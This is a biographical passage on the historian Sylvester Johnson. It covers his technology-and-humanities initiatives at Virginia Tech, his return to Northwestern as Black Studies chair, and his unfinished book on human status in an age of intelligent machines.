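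The centre's programme was broader than its publicity suggested. Its *Spring 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists faculty talks on Black freedom claims in Pennsylvania, magic in early Christian texts and children's learning with technology, as well as researchers' talks in local pubs. Virginia Tech's *Spring 2021 Newsletter* (2021) advertised sessions on Czech opera and home birth. The centre also hosted the 2021 Virginia Humanities Conference online, on democracy, technology and social justice. In 2022 Johnson and colleagues started an annual Humanities Week.

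### Tech for Humanity

In 2019 Virginia Tech made Johnson executive director of Tech for Humanity, an initiative meant to involve all nine of its colleges in studying how technology affects society and how technology should be governed. The plans included interdisciplinary research, meetings with decision-makers and new teaching, according to the announcement, published in the Augusta Free Press as *'Tech for Humanity' to ensure technologies serve humanity*.

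Virginia Tech was then planning an Innovation Campus in Alexandria, less than two miles from Amazon's future second headquarters. The College of Engineering would train computer scientists and software engineers there, while Johnson's centre would help with technology policy and the ethics of artificial intelligence. This gave humanists a place in a very large technical project, but the announcement gave them no power to stop or change what the engineers built.

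In 2019 the centre and the university's Center for Human–Computer Interaction held a workshop called "Algorithms That Make You Think", where historians, data scientists and community members discussed how algorithms produce unjust outcomes. By early 2021 the initiative had a Tech4Humanity Lab, which studied surveillance, censorship and the misuse of data as threats to human security.

### The case for human-centred governance

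Johnson argues for this work by claiming that algorithms, working with people, will increasingly make the major decisions that shape society. In a magazine essay quoted in Virginia Tech's *'Future Humans, Human Futures' to explore humanity* (2020), he warns that people already vulnerable because of race, gender identity, disability or wealth will "face greater marginalization" unless society changes how technology works.

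In Virginia Tech's *Future-Proofing the Future*, Johnson describes technology as a tool that will produce institutionalised inequality if people let it operate in line with the status quo. A lender could, for example, train a program on its past decisions. If its staff had unfairly refused applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the program would learn to refuse them too, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Johnson thinks deliberate correction can prevent such outcomes, but people have to decide first what counts as fair. He wants the humanities involved in that decision because they study ethics, history and power.

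Rebecca Hester, a Virginia Tech scholar who took part in the initiative, gives the example of proposals to track asylum seekers with microchips. She would first ask whether the problem lies with immigrants, with how others see them, or with security. An engineer told only to build a better tracking system may never have reason to ask that question.

The lending example shows how a program can reproduce inequality, but Johnson predicts that algorithms will deepen it. Deepening it would require something more, such as one faulty program replacing thousands of separate human judgements, so that an applicant rejected by one lender has nowhere else to go. Algorithms are also easier to test for bias than loan officers, because an auditor can run the same application through a program twice, changing only the applicant's race. Johnson's prediction is therefore conditional, as he intends, since he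 says that deliberate correctives can make technology "transformative".

It is less obvious that the humanities should lead. Computer scientists measure bias, lawyers write rules against discrimination, and social scientists study who suffers from it. Johnson directed a humanities centre, so he had an institutional interest in the answer. His historical work also gives a reason for caution. Learned people wrote the theories of fetishism that others used to defend slavery, so a humanistic education does not by itself protect anyone.

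Johnson argues more persuasively that a system cannot be accountable unless it is inclusive, and that society will repeat its old inequities unless people of different races, genders and incomes take part. This applies to historians as much as to engineers. The argument does not settle how much authority those people should have, since a company can invite affected communities to a workshop and then ignore them. At Virginia Tech, Johnson mostly pursued governance through teaching, research and public discussion, and the centre also worked with the university's legislative liaisons to reach lawmakers.

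### The undergraduate minor

The largest grant was for teaching. The Mellon Foundation's *Technology for Humanity Pathways Minor* (2020) records a 51-month award of $665,000, made in March 2020, to create an undergraduate minor. Johnson was the principal investigator. According to Virginia Tech's *Mellon Foundation supports creation of a new Pathways minor* (2020), the minor would be open to students in any major, and the grant would also pay for nearly a hundred case studies that teachers anywhere could use for free. Johnson wanted the programme to redefine "technologist" to include people trained in the humanities.

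Virginia Tech's 2026–27 catalogue lists a Tech for Humanity minor that requires 18 credits, including "The Skeptic's Guide to AI" and "AI, Creativity, and the Art of Being Human". An earlier version instead required introductions to public interest technology and to science, technology and society, followed by two project courses. The change made artificial intelligence central to the minor and the introduction to public interest technology optional.

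It also moved the minor somewhat away from its original design. Virginia Tech's *Tech for Humanity Curriculum Development* says the courses would examine technology's relationship to inequality, including race, gender, labour and economic inequality. The present catalogue offers "Introduction to Technology and Race" and "Technology and Disability" only as electives. The required courses may well discuss inequality, but a student can now complete the minor without taking a course devoted to it.

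The case studies came close to the promised number. Virginia Tech's online collection, *Tech for Humanity*, holds 97 items, and the twenty most recent are all case studies, dated June and July 2025, about a year after Johnson left. The plan called for each case to give background, tell a real or hypothetical story, and then set out discussion questions and objections. Claire Wood's hypothetical case on collective memory is about an AI-generated documentary of a civil rights protest that never happened, which spreads widely before historians can intervene. Aaron Brantly's describes people with type 1 diabetes who built their own software to control insulin doses, outside the usual regulatory system. These are usable teaching materials, and the collection is the clearest product of the grant, but the number of cases doesn't show how many teachers have used them.

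### Religion, technology and farmworkers

The Henry Luce Foundation awarded Virginia Tech $500,000 in June 2020 for "Future Humans, Human Futures", a three-year project on religion, ethics and technology. Johnson planned summer institutes where scholars of religion and theology would learn from experts in artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and cybernetics, which he uses to mean combining humans with machines. The project would also include workshops, public summits and annual lectures.

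The research plan in Virginia Tech's *Future Humans-Human Futures* starts with the question "Can things do things?" Western thinkers had long derided Indigenous religions for treating objects as able to act. Johnson wanted scholars to take those religions seriously as sources of ideas about intelligent machines, alongside Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and other traditions. A theology in which objects can act offers a different starting point from one that reserves action for humans and God. Extending that idea from sacred objects in a living religion to commercial products designed to seem alive would still require a separate argument.

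The best-documented early result was a series of online English lessons for migrant farmworkers, which had little to do with intelligent machines. The grant set aside $20,000 for the lessons because of the pandemic. Twenty students and community members taught them in the autumn of 2020, working with the Legal Aid Justice Center and the Coalition for Justice. Many of the workers came from Mexico on temporary visas and lived in isolated camps on Virginia's Eastern Shore, and they had asked for the chance to learn English.

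The League of Women Voters' later *Bio Sketch of Sylvester Johnson for Publicity* describes Johnson as leading the project's institutes and symposia, which suggests that the main programme went ahead, but it is weak evidence of what the scholars learned or wrote. The foundation evidently thought the work worth continuing, because it later supported a meeting at the Library of Congress to build on this and related projects. Johnson and Timothy Beal of Case Western Reserve University led the meeting.

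### Searching the National Archives

The smallest of the three grants was closest to Johnson's project at Northwestern. The Mellon Foundation gave $44,000 to plan how artificial intelligence might help people search the digital catalogue of the U.S. National Archives. Bill Ingram of Virginia Tech's libraries led the work, with Johnson and Pamela Wright, the archives' chief innovation officer.

The two-day workshop they had planned in Arlington, Virginia, became five online sessions, held in April and early May 2021 according to the National Archives' *Exploring the Future Together* (2021). In the final report, *Ensuring Scholarly Access to Government Archives and Records*, Ingram and Johnson (2022) write that participants identified requirements, developed conceptual models and discussed a plan for a pilot project. The grant therefore produced roughly the planning it had funded, and a working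 search system would have needed more money.

Participants returned to the problem of bias throughout the sessions. If a program used on an archive recognises English surnames more reliably than Native American ones, researchers will find fewer records about Native Americans and may conclude that the government kept fewer.

### Public interest technology and the return to history

In December 2022 Virginia Tech promoted Johnson to associate vice provost for public interest technology, a field of teaching, research and practice that aims to make technology serve the public good. About fifty colleges and universities then belonged to a network devoted to the field. Virginia Tech's *Sylvester Johnson named associate vice provost for public interest technology* says he was to build agreement across the university's colleges and strengthen its ties with policy, human rights and civil liberties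 organisations.

One of his first tasks was to organise a national summit. Virginia Tech and New America, a Washington think tank, scheduled it for 29 June 2023, with funding from the Luce Foundation. The public could watch online, according to New America's *Tech for Humanity Summit* (2023). Johnson hoped it would bring together technology companies, federal agencies and human rights organisations.

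Johnson continued to work as a historian during these years. In 2022 New York University Press published *Religion and US Empire*, the collection he edited with Tisa Wenger, which includes his later chapter on Liberia. Its subject overlapped with his work on technology. The plan for the Luce project includes the question of whether people who are part machine will be treated as a separate race. That question makes little sense if race means ancestry or skin colour, but under Johnson's political definition a government could create such a race by ruling people with implants on different terms. The comparison has limits, because expensive enhancements may go first to people who already have power.

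Johnson was also writing a book on human identity when he left Virginia Tech. Virginia Tech (2024) announced that he would return to Northwestern and that Paul Quigley, a Civil War historian, would direct the centre from 1 July 2024. The announcement dates Johnson's earlier employment at Northwestern to 2014–17, the years of the machine-learning project, although he was teaching there by 2012. Looking back, he said one of his favourite projects was an education programme that he and a team of undergraduates had designed for River North Correctional Center, a Virginia prison. He taught humanities courses to inmates there for two years.

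## Return to Northwestern and present roles, 2024 to 2026

Johnson moved back to Northwestern in the summer or autumn of 2024. His successor took over Virginia Tech's humanities centre on 1 July, and Columbia University's event listing *American Religion is...Human* (2024) lists Johnson as a Northwestern scholar for a talk on artificial intelligence and religion on 28 October. The Chautauquan Daily's *Sylvester A. Johnson to talk work on human-centered approaches to tech* (2024) still gave his Virginia Tech titles when he lectured in July at the Chautauqua Institution, a summer centre for education and the arts in western New York. The newspaper may have used an old biography, so the article does little to narrow down the date of his move.

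Outdated biographies of Johnson are common. A speaker's page at the University of Colorado still listed him at Virginia Tech in June 2026. In December 2024 the podcast *Religion &* (2024) correctly introduced him as a Northwestern professor, but the teaching notes for the same episode, IU Indianapolis' *Religion & Future Humans Teaching Resources* (2024), called him director of the Virginia Tech centre.

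Before he left Virginia Tech, Johnson told the university that at Northwestern he wanted to build new collaborations between institutions that would be "translational and focused on the ethical governance of technology". Translational work turns research into something people outside universities can use. His post at Northwestern, however, was in Black Studies, and he soon led the department.

### Chair of Black Studies

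Johnson had belonged to the same department during his first period at Northwestern, when it was called African American Studies. It became Black Studies while he was away. The student journalist Butaney reported on the change in *Black Studies Department comes to fruition* in 2023, when Mary Pattillo was chair. Johnson therefore became chair after his return, but his undated welcome message doesn't say when. A chair at an American university is usually a professor who oversees a department's teaching, hiring and budget for a few years.

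In the message on Northwestern University's website, Johnson traces the department to student protest in 1968 and calls it one of the first of its kind in the country. That year Black students took over the Bursar's Office and demanded recognition of Black art, culture, literature and history. According to Pattillo, only two professors on campus then had any expertise in Black subjects. Northwestern hired two visiting professors after the protest, and one of them, the historian Lerone Bennett, later served briefly as the department's first chair. The department celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 2022, so it was founded a few years after the takeover.

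Johnson wants the department to combine rigorous scholarship with attention to the world outside the university. He says its subjects include the lasting effects of slavery, the experience of the African diaspora, and social movements that imagine different futures. He also writes that understanding the world requires deep knowledge of Black history, which makes Black Studies necessary to everyone.

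The department's mission statement is close to the argument of *African American Religions*. It commits the faculty to studying anti-Black racism together with settler colonialism and empire, and to looking beyond the United States and beyond relations between Black and white people. The resemblance probably reflects shared scholarly interests, as there is no sign that Johnson wrote the statement.

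His welcome message does not mention technology. Northwestern's directory of faculty experts, which journalists use to find people to interview, lists "Race and technology" first among his areas of expertise and Africana religions last.

### The journal

Johnson still edits the *Journal of Africana Religions*, which he founded with Edward Curtis, now editor emeritus. His co-editors are Danielle Boaz of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and Ayodeji Ogunnaike of McGill University. Anonymous reviewers assess research articles, while the editors judge short reviews, round-table discussions and experimental or creative work. The editors also choose pieces for a new section in which religious leaders and followers write about their own traditions. Its first theme is what the writer's faith means to them, according to Penn State University Press' *Journal of Africana Religions*.

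The journal now has a broad answer to the question that divided scholars at the 2013 symposium. It covers both the religions of African and African-descended people and religions that Africa's cultures have influenced. An article on Afro-Brazilian Pentecostals would qualify under the first part, and one on white Portuguese followers of Candomblé under the second. Paul Christopher Johnson, who had used those two groups to show how hard it was to choose between the definitions, sits on the editorial board. The drawback of including both is that editors have little reason to reject any submission as off topic.

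### The council's board

The board of the American Council of Learned Societies unanimously elected Johnson on 24 April 2026, together with Lizabeth Cohen, a historian at Harvard, and Ayanna Thompson, a Shakespeare scholar at Arizona State University (ACLS, 2026). His term ends in 2030. The council, a federation of scholarly associations in the humanities and related social sciences, awards research fellowships and argues publicly for the value of those fields.

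Board members jointly govern the council and choose its officers. At the April election, the board gave its treasurer a second term. Johnson had served in 2022 on a working group on public knowledge that the council ran with the Luce Foundation. Cohen chairs a new council initiative called Defending the Arts, Social Sciences, and Humanities.

Johnson also has two roles outside the university. The Center for Constitutional Rights, a New York legal organisation that brings civil and human rights cases, lists him as its treasurer. It also describes him as co-founder and chief executive of the Corporation for Public Interest Technology, which is named after the field he promoted at Virginia Tech. The Social Science Research Council uses his title at the corporation when it introduces him as a contributor on the governance of human-machine systems.

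### The Kluge Chair

The John W. Kluge Center at the Library of Congress in Washington brings a few prominent scholars to the library each year to use its collections. According to the American Folklore Society, the center fills eight chairs by nomination. The holders give talks and discuss their work informally with others at the library. The Chair in Technology and Society is for someone who studies the effects of rapid technological change.

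Johnson's biographies all list this chair for 2024 but differ on whether he still holds it. ACLS wrote in April 2026 that he "holds" the 2024 chair, while his board biography on the ACLS website says that he "was appointed to hold" it. The Center for Constitutional Rights says that he "served as" the chair. He probably no longer holds it, because these appointments are temporary and the title names a year that is over.

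Neither Johnson nor the Library of Congress seems to have published the dates of his residency or said what he worked on. In July 2024 the library published a post that Ainissa Ramirez, a materials scientist, wrote as Chair in Technology and Society (Library of Congress, 2024), and Johnson may have served before or after her. His appointment is good evidence of his standing as a scholar of technology, but it can't be linked to any particular piece of research.

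### Whether people can lose their human status

Johnson's unfinished book, tentatively titled *Do Robots Have Souls?* in July 2024, is about human identity in an age of intelligent machines and "human-machine symbiosis". He applies the biological term to people and machines joined so closely that it is hard to say where one stops. According to his ACLS biography, written after his election, he is still writing the book. It had not appeared by early December 2026.

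Johnson gave the fullest public version of its argument in an online lecture for Lafayette College on 21 April 2021. According to the Lafayette Humanities Center's summary, he argued that society must decide whether people augmented by artificial intelligence can lose their humanness before it decides whether machines can acquire it. People who ask whether machines will become human usually imagine the machine as separate from themselves.

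Johnson begins with people who already have machine parts, such as Claudia Mitchell with her bionic arm. If the arm changes her human status, a patient can become less human by accepting medical treatment, which few people would defend. If it doesn't, machine parts are compatible with full human status, and society loses one easy reason for refusing that status to a robot, that it is made of the wrong material. Johnson himself answered "Perhaps" when he raised the question of whether machines will then literally become human.

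The law could avoid this conclusion simply by saying that anyone born to human parents is human for life, whatever surgeons later add or remove. Mitchell would then still be human under the law, and nobody would have to accept any particular view about robots. Logically, neither question has to be answered before the other.

Johnson's historical work suggests why he would not rely on such a rule. Enslaved Africans were born to human parents, yet governments treated them as property. Being biologically human has never been enough to guarantee a person human status, and the people who lost that status suffered for centuries. No machine has yet suffered comparable losses. This difference is a strong political reason, though not a logical one, for dealing with augmented people first.

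It still doesn't explain why anyone would want to take status away from a person with an implant. Millions of people have pacemakers or artificial joints, and nobody proposes to treat them as less than human. Mitchell's arm also restores an ability she had lost, which makes her an easy case. Harder cases are likely to come from the armed forces. The lecture's abstract (Lafayette College, 2021) extends the argument from medical therapy to "military super-soldiers" and says that efforts to combine soldiers with intelligent machines have begun to have far-reaching consequences.

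A soldier might have a brain implant that belongs to the army and helps select targets. The army might update it without asking him, or remove it when he leaves. After an unlawful killing, the soldier might say that the implant made the choice, while the manufacturer might say that he did. He could keep every formal right, and never be declared less than human, yet still lose control over part of his own mind. Johnson's worry is more convincing in this form than as a fear that the law will one day declare people with prostheses less than human.

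Some of his other examples are machines that act at a distance from people. Katsipoutis-Varkanis, who reported the lecture, mentions the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile, an American weapon that pursues its target by itself after a person launches it. Another is the robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016. Officers operated that robot remotely, so we can learn little from it about machines making decisions.

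Perhaps the most useful example is from 2016, when, according to the same report, federal road-safety regulators agreed to recognise self-driving cars developed by Waymo as drivers, a status only people had held before. The regulators needed someone or something to count as the driver under rules written for humans, and they didn't have to decide whether a car thinks. This supports Johnson's view that institutions settle such questions, but it also suggests that they may do so one function at a time. A machine could become a driver, and later perhaps an author or a company director, without any court ruling on whether it is human.

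Events since 2021 have made it seem less certain that the public will take up Johnson's questions in the order he gave them. His examples of humanlike machines were Google Duplex, which telephoned restaurants to make reservations, and Project Debater, which argued with people on complex topics. Ordinary chatbots now do far more. Many more people talk to a chatbot than will ever have a bionic limb, so the public may well argue about the status of machines before it thinks much about augmented people. Johnson could accept this and still hold that augmented people should come first because, unlike machines, they have rights they could lose.

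Johnson does not expect everyone to agree. At Lafayette, he said that people also disagree about voting and equal marriage rights, but societies have to settle those questions anyway. He used this to argue for "humanistic leadership", by which he seems to mean giving people trained in history and ethics a part in the decision.

### What a soul would be

The thinkers Johnson draws on use "soul" in a wider sense than the part of a person that survives death. The Lafayette abstract starts with Aristotle, for whom the soul is what makes a body a living thing. Plants have the capacity to feed and grow, animals can also perceive, and humans can also reason. In this sense, asking whether a robot has a soul means asking which of those capacities it has, and whether it has them the way living things do.

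Aristotle would probably have said no. In *On the Soul* he says that if an axe were a natural living body, its power to cut would be its soul. But an axe is a tool, so it has no soul, however well it cuts. A robot that reasons well is still an artefact, so Johnson would have to explain why Aristotle's distinction between living bodies and tools should no longer settle the question. Mitchell's arm helps his case because it is a tool that has become part of a living body.

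Ibn Rushd, the other philosopher in the abstract, argued in his long commentary on Aristotle's book that all human beings share a single intellect, and that individuals think by connecting their own sensations and images with it. If thought does not belong entirely to one person's body, it is less obvious that only a human body could take part in it. But the theory was controversial from the start, and it still required human thinkers to have their own sensations and images. Johnson used a different part of Ibn Rushd's work, the distinction between sensing and knowing, in his later lecture on robots and pain.

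Johnson discussed these subjects again in "Religion & Future Humans", a 12 December 2024 episode of the podcast *Religion &*. The other speakers were Philip Goff, a historian who directs the centre in Indianapolis that produces the podcast; Andrea Jain, who writes about yoga and capitalism; and Leonard McKinnis, who studies Black religious movements. They talked about the future of the humanities, surveillance and artificial intelligence, and how religion affects all three.

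The reading list that IU Indianapolis supplied with the episode has far more on the FBI than on artificial intelligence. It also includes Stephen Haynes's *Noah's Curse*, which Johnson assigned to his own students in 2006. A teacher who followed the list would come to Johnson's ideas about machines mainly through his earlier subjects. That is reasonable, since he drew his claim that governments decide who counts as human from the history of race before he applied it to technology.

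His next announced talk on the subject, "Do Robots Have Souls?", has the same title as the book. Northwestern University lists it for 27 January 2027, as part of a series that its humanities institute started in autumn 2026. Northwestern's *HumAIn* describes the series as a programme of talks, a book club, conferences and help with developing courses, all on what it means to be human in an age of artificial intelligence.
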